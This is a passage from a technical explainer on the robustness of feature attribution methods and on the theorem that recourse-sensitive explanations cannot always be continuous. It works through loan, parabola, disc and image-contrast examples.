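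A fixed baseline can also make attributions depend on how the data is recorded. Dombrowski and colleagues describe earlier work that added a constant to every input image and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. Some methods then gave different attributions. In the loan model, the bank could record income as the amount above 10 and raise the intercept from 30 to 35. Every score would stay the same, but with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients would give the refused applicant's income +15 instead of +20.

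### Smoothing gives a guarantee

Some attributions are provably robust. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME that they call C-LIME. It draws its variations from a normal distribution around x, weights them equally and fits a linear function without a penalty. With enough samples, both methods converge to the same attribution:

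φᵢ(x) = cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

Here a is a noisy copy of x, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and cov is the covariance across many copies.

An attribution that averages the model's slope over noisy copies of the input is Lipschitz if the slope never exceeds some limit G. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap almost entirely, so their average slopes can differ only because of the small part that doesn't overlap. Agarwal and colleagues give the Lipschitz constant as K = G/(2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, but this is too small. For f = |x|, where G = 1, their constant is 0.5/σ, yet the attribution changes at a rate of 0.80/σ around x = 0. Their proof omits a factor of 2, and restoring it gives K = G/σ, which is safe.

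A larger σ makes the attribution more robust but less local. At x = 0.5, the slope of |x| is 1. SmoothGrad gives almost exactly 1 with σ = 0.1, but 0.38 with σ = 1. As σ grows further, the attribution approaches 0 everywhere, which is again perfectly robust but useless as an explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks on simulated data and on real data about company bankruptcies and online shopping. The attributions of neighbouring inputs became nearly identical as the number of samples grew, and SmoothGrad needed only about 200. But the main test set σ to 1, as wide as the spread of each feature in the two real datasets, so steady attributions were to be expected. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME as people usually run it, because the standard software first sorts numerical features into bins.

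### A bound for SHAP

SHAP has a guarantee too, if the model does not change too fast. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, cover methods that remove features and summarise the effects. They show that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖

where g depends on how the method removes features and h on how it summarises the effects. Let L be the fastest rate at which the model's output can change.

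For interventional SHAP, g = L. The payoff v(S) is an average of model outputs, and the values that replace the missing features are the same for x and x′. Each output changes by at most L · ‖x − x′‖, so their average does too.

For conditional SHAP, the replacement values depend on the known features, so they also shift when the input changes. This gives g = L + 2BM, where B is the largest size of the output and M limits how fast the distribution of replacement values can change. M is 0 for independent features. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, the formula for M gives about 1.05, which adds 2.1 to L if the model outputs probabilities (B = 1).

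The factor h is 2√d for SHAP. A SHAP value averages differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The two payoffs can each change by g · ‖x − x′‖ in opposite directions, so each SHAP value can change by twice that. If all d values change by that much, the length of the attribution vector's change is √d times as large. RISE averages the model's output over random masks that keep a feature, without subtracting anything, so its h is √d.

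In the loan model, L is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12, and with two features the bound for interventional SHAP is about 3.2, whereas the true K is 1. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative, partly because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere. For images with thousands of pixels, the factor √d makes the bound even looser.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that a related bound can't be improved in general, because some models reach it exactly. The bound multiplies L by how fast the explanation changes with the model's output. This approach is a poor fit for SHAP, since two applicants can have the same score but different SHAP values. An applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 10 also scores 30, but has SHAP values of −15 and +2.

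SHAP is robust under weaker conditions on the model than the gradient, which is robust only if the model's slope changes slowly. For f = |x|, the gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, while the SHAP value is |x| minus a constant and has a Lipschitz constant K of 1.

Random forests and boosted trees have no finite L, so the theorem doesn't cover some of the models that people most often explain with SHAP. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) partly fills this gap by requiring the limit L to hold only with a certain probability for pairs of nearby inputs. Its guarantee for SHAP also holds with some probability, and the constant for ordinary distance is still 2√d · L.

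Developers can lower a neural network's L during training. Lin and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights. On a wine-quality dataset and three image datasets, more weight decay made SHAP values change less when they added noise to the input. Accuracy hardly changed on three of the four datasets, but large amounts of weight decay made the biggest network less accurate.

### Certified attributions

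A certificate guarantees that a particular explanation holds for every input within a stated distance. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, produce one for each pixel, with any attribution method:

1. Add random noise to the image 100 times, and compute the attribution each time.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
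3. Certify a pixel if it almost certainly has the same label in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

With noise of σ = 0.15, the guarantee covers every image change of length 0.10 or less. It applies to the smoothed yes/no map, not to the original attribution.

One study tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. At the level of input pixels, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and two similar methods had almost no certified pixels. RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

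The guaranteed distance is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over one of their images moves each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. The random noise in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment was over 100 times larger.

Anani and colleagues also found attributions that were robust but not faithful. Gradient maps computed at a network's last spatial layer were among the most robust, because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four photographs arranged in a square, these maps were no better than chance at picking out the photograph that contained the class in question. They still did well on a deletion test, apparently because deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network.

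*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies the stability of the prediction rather than the attribution. The method keeps only the features that an explanation selects, adds a few more at random, and estimates how often the prediction stays the same. About 150 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. In one example, adding three patches to LIME's explanation of a sea turtle changed the prediction to coral reef. The method works with any model, but it doesn't show whether a similar image would get a similar attribution.

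Researchers still disagree about what a robustness score should measure. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) objects that current scores largely ignore differences in the model's output, so a weakness of the network can be mistaken for a weakness of the attribution method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes an alternative that divides the change in the attribution by the change in the output instead of the change in the input. For the two applicants on either side of the 10-point penalty, this lowers the ratio to 1 from about 1,000, which is fairer to SHAP. But on the small circle, where the gradient turns while the output stays at 0.01, the ratio becomes infinite even though the gradient is correct at every point.

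## Why can an attribution that offers recourse not always be robust?

Two people with almost the same features can need opposite advice. In the simplest case, one has to raise a feature and the other has to lower it. A continuous attribution can change from negative to positive only by passing through zero, where it provides no advice. Fokkema and colleagues generalize this observation into a theorem that covers every attribution method.

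Robustness and recourse are each easy to achieve without the other. A constant attribution is robust because it is continuous. A counterfactual explanation provides recourse whenever recourse is possible, because it is an input y near the original input x that gets the desired decision. The difference y − x counts as an attribution because it has one entry per feature, and it gives the direction from x to y.

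### What counts as recourse

The definition starts with a utility function u(x, y), which measures how much someone with features x gains by changing them to y. A threshold τ sets the smallest gain that is enough. An applicant who only wants the loan has u(x, y) = f(y) and τ = 40. Someone who wants to raise their credit score by at least τ points has u(x, y) = f(y) − f(x), and someone who wants to raise a probability by a given percentage uses the ratio f(y)/f(x).

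People can't change their features without limit, so the definition includes a reach δ, the greatest distance anyone can move. It also includes a set C(x) of permitted changes, since nobody can lower their age and many people can change only a few things at once. The attainable changes that are also sufficient form the set

T(x) = { y in C(x) : ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ and u(x, y) ≥ τ }

An attribution is recourse sensitive if, for every x where T(x) is not empty, there is some positive number α for which x + α · φ(x) lies in T(x). This means that the person can start at x, move in the direction of the attribution, and get a good enough outcome without moving farther than they are able to.

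The refused loan applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and a score of 30. Suppose there are no constraints and δ is 10. The gradient is (0.5, −1), and moving along it with α = 8 gives an income of 44 and a debt of 12. That point scores exactly 40 and is 8.9 away, within δ, so the gradient offers recourse. The SHAP values are (−5, −8). In that direction, the score reaches 40 only at an income of 30.9 and a debt of 5.5, which is 17 away and beyond δ, so the SHAP values don't offer recourse.

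If δ were 20, SHAP would satisfy the definition, although it points towards earning less. The definition is deliberately permissive. When several directions work, any of them counts, even the one that requires the largest change. The length of the attribution doesn't matter, and where no recourse exists, the attribution may be anything. A stricter definition, such as one that demanded the smallest change, would be harder to satisfy, so an impossibility result for the permissive version also applies to stricter ones.

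Fokkema and colleagues are equally lenient about robustness. They require only continuity, so their result also rules out the stricter Lipschitz condition.

### The theorem

The theorem has four conditions, all of them mild.

- People can move some distance δ greater than zero.
- The utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. There are two output values, z₁ and z₂, such that going from z₁ to z₂ is enough and staying at z₁ is not.
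- The constraints are of one of three kinds: none at all, a cap on how many features can change, or a fixed list of directions in which people can move.
- The space of inputs contains a straight segment longer than δ, and the constraints let anyone on the segment move to any other point on it.

The second condition rules out cases where people can never be satisfied or already are. The fourth leaves room for the counterexample and excludes features that people can change in only one direction, such as years of education.

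Under these conditions, there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The order of that sentence is important. One model defeats every attribution method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. But the theorem does not claim that every model does this. On the loan model without constraints, the constant gradient points the quickest way to a higher score, so it is continuous and recourse sensitive. (Some curved models also allow both.)

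### The proof for a parabola

In this example, the model has a single feature x and computes f(x) = x². People want to raise the output by at least τ = 0.5, and they can change x by at most δ = 1 in either direction.

Consider moving left first. The curve is a valley, so among all the moves to the left, either the longest one or no move at all gives the highest output. The longest move changes the output by

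(x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x

which is at least 0.5 exactly when x is at most 0.25. By symmetry, moving right is enough exactly when x is at least −0.25.

| Where the person is | Is moving left enough? | Is moving right enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.25 | yes | no |
| From −0.25 to 0.25 | yes | yes |
| Above 0.25 | no | yes |

Everyone has some recourse, so a recourse-sensitive attribution must give everyone a usable direction. It must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is also continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. A person at that point could succeed by moving either way, but the attribution gives them no direction. So no attribution is both continuous and recourse sensitive for this model.

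The problem arises in the middle interval, where people have the most options. Each person there could correctly be told either "left" or "right", but the advice has to switch from one to the other somewhere in the interval. A designer can only choose where.

If people could move by only 0.5, the conflict would disappear. Nobody between −0.25 and 0.25 could gain enough by moving in either direction, so the attribution could pass through zero there and still offer recourse to everyone able to get it.

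### Other goals and more features

The parabola works for someone who wants to raise the output by a fixed amount. For other goals, Fokkema and colleagues replace it with a valley with a flat floor. If δ is 8, for example, the output is z₁ for x between −6 and 6 and z₂ for x ≤ −7 or x ≥ 7, with straight ramps in between. The person is satisfied if the output reaches z₂ but not if it stays at z₁.

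Someone on the floor can reach the left-hand side by moving 8 or less if x is at most 1, and the right-hand side if x is at least −1, so everyone on the floor has recourse. Someone strictly between 2 and 6 stays on the floor after moving left by 8 or less, so the attribution has to point right there. Strictly between −6 and −2, it has to point left. The rest of the argument is the same as for the parabola.

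This covers both the bank's applicant, who only cares about being above a cut-off, and the person who wants to raise a probability by some percentage. It requires only the pair z₁ and z₂ from the utility function.

With more features, the model can be chosen to depend on only one of them. Along a line on which only that feature changes, the attribution's entry for it has to go from negative to positive, so it is zero somewhere. The other entries may be large at that point, but changing the features they correspond to leaves the output at z₁. If the permitted segment runs diagonally through the input space, one can shift and rotate the model to fit it, since shifts and rotations don't change distances.

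The valley in the published proof needs a segment 1.75 times as long as δ, although the theorem requires only one longer than δ. The theorem is still correct, because the same argument works on any segment longer than δ if the ramps start just beyond δ/2 from the centre and are steep enough.

The parabola is a realistic model, unlike the flat-floored valley. Fokkema and colleagues expect recourse and robustness to conflict whenever people in one region have to go left, people in another have to go right, and the two sets of options partly overlap. Just adding a squared feature to a linear model can create these conditions, and decision trees and neural networks can easily produce them too.

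### How particular methods fail

SmoothGrad is always continuous, so the theorem implies that it must fail to give recourse somewhere. On f = x², the slope at a noisy copy x + ε is 2x + 2ε, and the noise averages out to zero, so the attribution is 2x. It correctly points left for negative x and right for positive x, but it is zero at x = 0. SmoothGrad therefore fails only at that point, and no continuous attribution can fail at fewer points on this model.

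Integrated Gradients does much worse in Fokkema and colleagues' other example. The model is the bell curve f = exp(−x²), the baseline is 0, and people want to divide the output by a factor τ. If τ = √e ≈ 1.65 and δ = 1, dividing the output by τ means increasing x² by 0.5, so the table for the parabola applies here unchanged.

With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution:

φ(x) = exp(−x²) − 1

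This attribution is zero at x = 0 and negative everywhere else. Everyone therefore gets the advice to move left, except the person at 0, who gets none. This advice is wrong for everyone above 0.25. For example, at x = 0.5, the output is 0.78 and the attribution is −0.22. Moving left by up to 1 can't get the output below 0.78, while moving right by 1 reduces it to 0.11.

A better reading divides the attribution by x, the person's difference from the baseline, to get an average slope. Someone who wants a lower output should move against that slope, so the advice is

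(1 − exp(−x²)) / x

which is negative on the left and positive on the right, as it should be. But as x approaches 0 it shrinks to zero, and at 0 it again gives no direction. Any rule for turning attributions into advice is itself an attribution method in the sense of the theorem, so a cleverer continuous rule can reduce the number of people it fails but can't get it to zero.

Much of SHAP's failure on the parabola has nothing to do with the theorem, because continuity accounts for a failure at only one point. The SHAP value is x² minus the average of x². If people follow a standard normal distribution, that average is 1, so the value is negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside. SHAP therefore sends people between 0.25 and 1 to the left and people below −1 to the right. Both directions are wrong, and these two groups make up about 40% of the population.

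### Opposite advice near the centre of a circle

Counterfactual explanations choose the other side of the trade. They always provide recourse where it exists, so on some models they have to jump.

Suppose a model with two features accepts everyone on or outside a circle of radius 1 and refuses everyone inside it. A natural counterfactual method sends each refused person to the nearest accepted point. It sends someone at (0.01, 0) to (1, 0) and someone at (−0.01, 0) to (−1, 0). The two people are only 0.02 apart, but their targets are 2 apart, and their attributions are (0.99, 0) and (−0.99, 0).

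Leofante and Potyka (2023) use this example in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* to show that the ratio of the change in advice to the change in the person has no upper limit. For a circle of radius r, people at x and −x get targets 2r apart, however close they are to the centre. At the centre, all points on the circle are equally near, and no choice among them makes the attribution continuous.

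Some counterfactual methods are also fragile because they search for a solution step by step, and a small difference in the starting point can lead them to a different solution. A better algorithm can fix this, but in the circle example even a method that finds the nearest accepted point exactly is fragile.

The circle example shows that one method's attribution jumps. Whether every other method must also fail depends on δ, the distance people can move. If δ is at least 2, a constant attribution of (1, 0) works for everybody, because anyone inside the circle who moves right will leave it within a distance of 2. This attribution is perfectly robust and satisfies the definition of recourse, but it is bad advice for someone at (−0.99, 0), who would have to move almost 2 to the right when moving 0.01 to the left would be enough.

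If δ is between 1 and 2, no attribution can both offer recourse and be robust. Someone just inside the edge of the disc can't cross to the far side, so the advice there never points straight at the centre. Along a circle just inside the edge, the outward direction makes one full turn, and advice that is never exactly opposite to it must also make one full turn. If the attribution is continuous and never zero, the number of turns can't change as the circle shrinks, because it is a whole number. But on a tiny circle around the centre, continuity makes all the advice nearly the same, so it makes no full turns. The attribution must therefore jump or be zero somewhere inside the disc.

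Few methods for robust counterfactuals address small changes in the person's own features. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) surveyed 35 methods in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* and found only five that did. Eighteen were designed for a separate requirement, keeping a counterfactual valid when the model changes.

### A demonstration with profile pictures

Fokkema and colleagues also tested LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on a toy image classifier. They made 53 grey pictures from a user icon, each showing a person against a plain background, and labelled them by hand as accepted if the contrast was high enough. The model is

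f(x) = (average brightness of the person − average brightness of the background)²

The model accepts a picture if f(x) is at least 5,961, which means a difference of about 77 brightness levels or more in either direction. With this cut-off, it agreed with every label.

They discuss two rejected pictures in detail. Darkening the background would get the first one accepted. The gradient methods pointed towards this change. LIME also did so when it used its default way of dividing the image into patches, giving positive values to the person and negative ones to the surroundings. SHAP did not provide recourse, and neither did LIME when it received the person and the background as two ready-made patches.

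In the second picture, every method gave all pixels the same value. This value was zero for the gradient methods, slightly negative for SHAP, and large and positive for LIME with two patches. None of these attributions helps the person, because brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly doesn't change the contrast. The person could still have had the picture accepted by making the background much darker.

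(The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients in this experiment leaves out the distance from the baseline. Including it makes no difference to the second picture, where the attribution is zero either way.)

This example works like the parabola, with pixels as features. The output is the square of the contrast, so the second picture, which has zero contrast, is at the minimum. If the person were slightly lighter than the background, the gradient would point toward lightening the person and darkening the background, and if the person were slightly darker, it would point the opposite way.

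The experiment is weak evidence about real systems, because the model is a formula that its designers wrote down and the second picture is the case where a gradient has to vanish. The first picture is arguably more worrying for SHAP, since it isn't at the bottom of the valley and the gradient provided usable recourse there.

### Do failures at isolated points matter?

If the failures happen only at points such as a contrast of exactly zero or the exact centre of a circle, one could accept them, because nobody is exactly at such a point. Fokkema and colleagues consider this objection for counterfactual explanations where people simply want to get into a preferred class. There the method can jump only at points that have more than one nearest accepted point. Paul Erdős proved in 1945 that such points have measure zero, so if people's features follow a smooth distribution, the probability that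 someone is exactly at one is zero.

They reply that even if nobody is exactly on a jump, everyone close to it can find someone similar who got very different advice. In extreme cases, every person could be close to a jump. They conclude that the problem shouldn't be ignored just because the jumps have measure zero.

The reply applies less obviously to SmoothGrad, whose attributions don't jump. On the parabola, people at −0.001 and 0.001 get attributions of −0.002 and 0.002, which are almost equal, but the first points left and the second points right. The definition of recourse sensitivity ignores length, so people are supposed to follow the direction, and that flips. SmoothGrad stays continuous only by making its attributions shorter near the flip. If every attribution had to be at least 1 long so that people could read it, the jump on the parabola would be at least 2.

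How many people a jump affects depends on what counts as similar. Suppose a lender offers one loan to people who earn up to 30,000 dollars and another to people who earn at least 50,000, and refuses everyone between. The nearest loan changes at 40,000, so the advice switches there from earning less to earning more. If incomes in the refused range are evenly spread and "similar" means within 1,000 dollars, a tenth of the refused applicants could have a similar person who gets the opposite advice. If it means within 100 dollars, only one in a hundred could. In the circle, the advice switches at a single point instead of along a line, so the share of people affected falls faster as the definition of "similar" narrows. If people are evenly spread over the disc, 1% of them are within 0.1 of the centre and 0.01% are within 0.01.

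The medial axis of a set is the collection of points that have more than one nearest point in the set. Mérigot (2010), in *Size of the medial axis and stability of Federer's curvature measures*, notes that the medial axis of a generic closed and bounded set is dense, so everyone is arbitrarily close to a point on it. However, generic sets in this technical sense look more like scattered dust than like the region a trained model accepts.

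Mérigot also proves a more reassuring result about the part of the medial axis that is at least some fixed distance from the set and where the nearest points lie in clearly different directions. Covering this part with balls of a small radius η takes at most a constant times 1/ηᵈ⁻¹ balls, where d is the number of features. Each ball has a volume proportional to ηᵈ, so the total volume is at most proportional to η.

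That part includes every large jump that matters for recourse. If two nearest accepted points are a distance J apart, the person must be at least J/2 from both of them. Since the person can't go further than δ, the two points must lie in noticeably different directions. So if we halve the distance that counts as similar, the bound on how many people are near a large jump halves too, as long as people aren't heavily concentrated in one place. But the constant in the bound can grow exponentially with the number of features, in which case the bound is of little use for a model with hundreds of features.

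Experiments give only a rough idea of how much the advice changes in practice. Leofante and Potyka trained small neural networks on five datasets, added random noise to people's features, and compared the counterfactuals before and after. They used DiCE, a popular method that returns several counterfactuals, up to five in this case. On a diabetes dataset, the counterfactuals were on average 1.06 away from the person, and the noise moved them by 0.18. On a dataset of online news articles, the figures were 1.47 and 0.61. Part of this movement may come from DiCE's search procedure rather than the shape of the model. But a list with options on both sides of the person can also hide a jump that a single counterfactual would show.

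The reply by Fokkema and colleagues shows that many people can receive advice that differs from their neighbours', but not that the advice is bad. Suppose two refused people are a distance s apart, and each is sent to the nearest accepted point. If one follows the other's advice instead, then by the triangle inequality they travel at most 2s further than necessary. For example, a person near the centre of the circle, at (−0.01, 0), is 0.99 from the nearest accepted point. A neighbour just across the centre is sent in the opposite direction, to (1, 0). If the first person follows that advice, they travel 1.01, which is only 0.02 further.

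So a jump of this kind does little harm to an applicant who just wants the loan and can change more than the minimum required, but it does more harm to the lender's credibility when two similar applicants compare their letters. Leofante and Potyka also mention a fairness problem, since earlier work showed that someone can manipulate a fragile method to offer easier changes to a favoured group. A continuous attribution that avoids the jump by fading to zero gives the person in the middle nothing to act on. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse when the purpose is to help people change a decision, and the fact that following a neighbour's advice takes little extra effort supports their choice.

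## Which models allow both recourse and robustness?

Recourse and robustness are compatible if people only want acceptance, can change any of their features, and face a model whose accepted region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for every continuous model, using the attribution

φ(x) = P(x) − x

where P(x) is the accepted point nearest to x. Because the model is continuous, the region includes its own edge, so a nearest point exists. There can't be two of them, because the point halfway between them would also lie in the region and would be nearer to x. With only one nearest point, there is nothing for the advice to switch to when x moves slightly. A standard result about convex sets gives even more: the attributions of two people never differ by more than the people themselves do, so the Lipschitz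 constant K is 1.

The loan model meets the condition because its accepted region is everything on one side of a straight line. For the refused applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, the attribution is (4, −8). If the income were 41, the attribution would be (3.8, −7.6).

A bank that requires an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 10 also has a convex accepted region. If meeting either requirement is enough, the region is L-shaped and not convex. An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 then has two nearest accepted points, one reached by earning 5 more and the other by owing 5 less. A small change in the applicant's income or debt can switch the nearest-point advice from one to the other.

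### Acceptance inside and outside a disc

Suppose a model accepts everyone inside a disc of radius 1 and refuses everyone outside it. The disc is convex, and the nearest accepted point for anyone refused is straight towards the centre. People on opposite sides get opposite advice, but the advice changes gradually as you move around the disc. All the directions point to the centre, where the attribution can safely be zero because people there are already accepted.

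If the model instead accepts people outside the disc, people at the centre need advice. As the previous section showed, recourse and robustness then conflict if the distance δ that people can move is at least 1 but less than 2, but not if it is 2 or more. They also don't conflict if δ is below 1. People near the centre then can't leave the disc, so the attribution φ(x) = x, which points straight outwards and shrinks to zero at the centre, helps everyone who can be helped. Convexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and whether a model allows both properties can depend on how far people can move.

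### Goals that depend on the starting point

Some people want to raise their score by a certain amount, so what is enough depends on where they start. Let U(x) be the set of permitted inputs that would be enough for a person at x, however far away. Fokkema and colleagues require this set to be closed and to change without sudden breaks as x changes, a property called hemi-continuity. It has two halves:

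- Upper hemi-continuity means that a tiny step never makes an option appear far from all the options the person already had.
- Lower hemi-continuity means that a tiny step never makes an option disappear without leaving another one close to it.

If both conditions hold, the nearest-point attribution offers recourse and is continuous on the set of people with only one nearest option. In the loan model, everyone who wants ten more points gets the same advice, (4, −8). For f = x² with a desired increase of τ = 0.5, the options are all points at least √(x² + 0.5) from zero. The edges of this set move smoothly with x, so U is hemi-continuous. Only the person at x = 0 has two nearest options, so the attribution jumps only there, from about −0.71 to 0.71.

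Fokkema and colleagues also give an example that allows both properties although it looks like the disc. People want to double the output of f = exp(b‖x‖), which they can do by moving straight outwards by ln(2)/b, or 6.9 if b = 0.1. The attribution is continuous only because the example leaves the origin out of the input space. This continuity is of little practical use to people at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0), who still get opposite advice, each of length 6.9.

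They also give conditions for continuity everywhere, but these don't quite suffice. The input space must be closed and bounded, and the utility u(x, y) must be continuous and, for each x, concave in y (its graph never bends upwards). These conditions hold when inputs range from 0 to 1, the utility is −x(1 − y) and the threshold is 0, yet the attribution is not continuous. At x = 0, every y meets the threshold, so the nearest option is to stay put and the attribution is 0. At any x above 0, only y = 1 meets it, so the attribution jumps to almost 1 just above x = 0. Such cases can't occur if the input space is also convex and everyone has at least one option whose utility is above the threshold.

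### When people can change only one feature

Fokkema and colleagues find the exact condition for a model with a single feature. Let L be the set of people for whom some move to the left is enough, R the set for whom some move to the right is enough, and O the set for whom staying put is enough. A continuous attribution that offers recourse exists if and only if we can assign everyone in these sets advice that works for them ("left", "right" or "stay") so that the resulting groups meet two conditions. The "left" and "right" groups must be separated, meaning that neither contains a point of the other's edge, and the "stay" group, together with its edge, must not overlap the other two. For example, the numbers below 0 and the numbers above 0 are separated, but adding 0 to either group would mean they no longer are.

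The condition is necessary because a continuous attribution that is negative throughout a group can't be positive at the group's edge. It is also sufficient because separated groups leave room for a margin around each one that doesn't overlap the other. The attribution can then start at zero at the outer edge of each margin and become negative toward the left group and positive toward the right group.

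For f = x, with a desired increase of τ = 0.5 and δ = 1, everyone belongs to R and nobody to L, so the constant attribution 1 works. For f = x², as in the earlier proof, everyone has recourse, but people on the far left have to go left and people on the far right have to go right. An unbroken line can't be divided into two separated parts, so recourse and robustness conflict. L and R for this model meet or overlap whenever δ² ≥ τ, so with τ = 0.5 the conflict begins at δ ≈ 0.71.

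Overlap alone is not the problem. The lender from the earlier example offers loans to people who earn up to $30,000 or at least $50,000, and refuses everyone in between.

| Possible change in income | Refused people who can move down | Refused people who can move up | Are both properties possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | up to 38,000 | from 42,000 | yes, with a gap between the groups |
| 15,000 | up to 45,000 | from 35,000 | no |
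| 20,000 | everyone | everyone | yes, by advising everyone to move up |

If one set contains the other, all the advice can come from the larger one. This makes the condition easy to check when nobody is satisfied at the start. One can break L and R into unbroken intervals, drop any interval that lies inside a larger one from the other set, assign each interval that occurs in both sets to either one, and see whether the two resulting sets are separated.

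Fokkema and colleagues extend the exact condition to models with many features, provided people can change only one feature at a time. Each feature now has one group for raising it and another for lowering it, and all these groups must be separated from one another. This requirement is demanding because advice can't change gradually from "earn more" to "owe less" without passing through advice to do both.

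Even the linear loan model can fail this test. Suppose applicants can change either income or debt by up to 25, but not both, and debt can't go below zero.

- An applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 5 scores 30. Paying off the debt gives only 35, so this applicant has to earn 20 more.
- An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 25. They would have to earn 30 more, which is out of reach, so they have to pay off 15 of debt.
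- The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, can do either.

A path runs from the first applicant through the refused one to the second, and everyone on it has recourse. Somewhere along that path the advice has to switch from income to debt, and a continuous attribution would be zero at the switch. If applicants could change both features at once, directing them to the nearest accepted point would again give continuous advice. Likewise, when people can change only one feature, even a model that accepts people inside the disc can't allow both recourse and robustness. Someone just to the right of the disc has to move left, someone just above it has to move down, and everyone between them has recourse too.

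So the guarantee for convex regions depends as much on which actions people can take as on the model, and using a linear model is not enough to ensure both recourse and robustness.

### Accepting the jumps or restricting the model

The simplest response to the conflict is to put recourse first and accept that the advice sometimes jumps. As the previous section explained, a jump between two nearly equal options does little harm to the applicants themselves. For tree ensembles, a lender can find out where the jumps may occur. These models divide the input space into boxes with a constant prediction, and *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) builds an exact index of the nearest box with the desired outcome. The index divides people into cells that share the same nearest box. The nearest option can jump only at the border between two cells, and it doesn't always jump there, because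 two neighbouring boxes may form one continuous region. The paper uses the index for speed and doesn't measure robustness, but a lender could use it to flag applicants who are close to a border.

Putting recourse first assumes that recourse is good for people. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) conclude in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that it is not reliably beneficial and can do harm at the system level.

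If applicants can change their features freely, using only models with a convex accepted region removes the jumps. Fokkema and colleagues consider this restriction unworkable because adding a squared feature to a linear model can already bring the conflict back. But this happens only if the squared feature has a positive weight, which raises the score at both extremes, as in the parabola. A negative weight lowers the score at the extremes and keeps the accepted region convex. The restriction therefore allows some non-linear models, but it excludes any model that accepts two separate kinds of applicant and refuses those in between.

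### Explaining in transformed features

Another option is to keep the model and describe it in features in which it is linear. For the disc with acceptance outside, Fokkema and colleagues write the model as

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1

which is linear in the two squares. At the centre, where the original features give no direction, the explanation is to increase x₁² and x₂², or in other words to get further from the centre in any way possible. Their profile pictures, which the model accepts if person and background differ enough in brightness, suit this approach well. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected picture, including the one with no contrast at all.

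The advice is robust because it leaves the choice of direction to the person, but they may need to know which direction works. On the parabola with δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, someone at x = −0.5 can succeed only by moving left. The advice "increase x²" doesn't rule out moving right, but they would then have to get to x = 0.87, which is 1.37 away and too far.

It is also easy to find features that make a model linear but lead to useless advice. For example, every model is linear in its own output, but the resulting advice, "increase your score", is perfectly robust and doesn't tell people how to do it. The approach is useful only to the extent that people can understand and control the new features, and contrast is an unusually good feature in this respect.

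### Reporting all the options

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest replacing the single attribution with a set of all the directions that offer recourse. People in the middle then hear about both left and right, so the method doesn't need a point where the advice switches from one to the other.

The parabola shows the limits of listing every attainable point that is sufficient. Take δ = 1 and τ = 0.5 again. A person at −0.26 can go left to anywhere between −1.26 and −0.753. On the right they would need to reach 0.753, but can only get to 0.74. A person at −0.25 can go left to anywhere between −1.25 and −0.75, or right to exactly 0.75, so a small change in starting point adds an option far from all the others.

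Upper hemi-continuity holds at −0.25, because a tiny step in either direction creates no option far from the existing ones. Lower hemi-continuity fails there, because a tiny step to the left removes the option at 0.75, and the nearest remaining option is at −0.75. The list therefore jumps by 1.5, by the usual measure of distance between sets, and does so again at 0.25. The single nearest-point attribution jumps only once, by 1.41.

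By this measure, the list is no more robust than the single attribution, but it is better for people. Two neighbours always share at least one direction, and the option that disappears is one that took all of a person's effort.

The jump comes from the cut-off at δ. Without it, the person at −0.26 would also see the right-hand option, marked as 1.013 away, and the list would change continuously. But people would have to judge for themselves which options they can manage. For plain acceptance, the list would be the whole accepted region, which is the same for everyone, so providing it would amount to publishing the bank's rule.

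Leofante and Potyka study a list with a different cut-off. It contains every accepted point that is at most ε farther from the person than the nearest one. Options right at the cut-off can still drop off the list if the person moves slightly, but when two people are less than ε/2 apart, each one's nearest option is on the other's list. This follows from the earlier bound, which showed that taking a neighbour's advice adds at most twice the distance between the two people.

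In continuous input spaces, such a list is usually infinite. If the model accepts points outside the disc and ε = 0.1, the list for a person near the centre contains every point on the circle. Leofante and Potyka therefore take nearby accepted examples from the data, keep those that lie in clearly different directions, and move each one towards the person until it is just inside the accepted region. They report at most five options.

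In the noise experiments described earlier, these options moved an average of 0.09 on the diabetes data and 0.21 on the news data, less than DiCE's did. But they also started closer to the person, at distances of 0.52 and 0.75. Relative to each method's starting distance, both methods' options moved about 17% on the diabetes data. These options had a clear advantage only on the news data, where they moved 28% compared with 41% for DiCE's. The theoretical guarantee does not cover the shortened list.

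### Other distances and causal constraints

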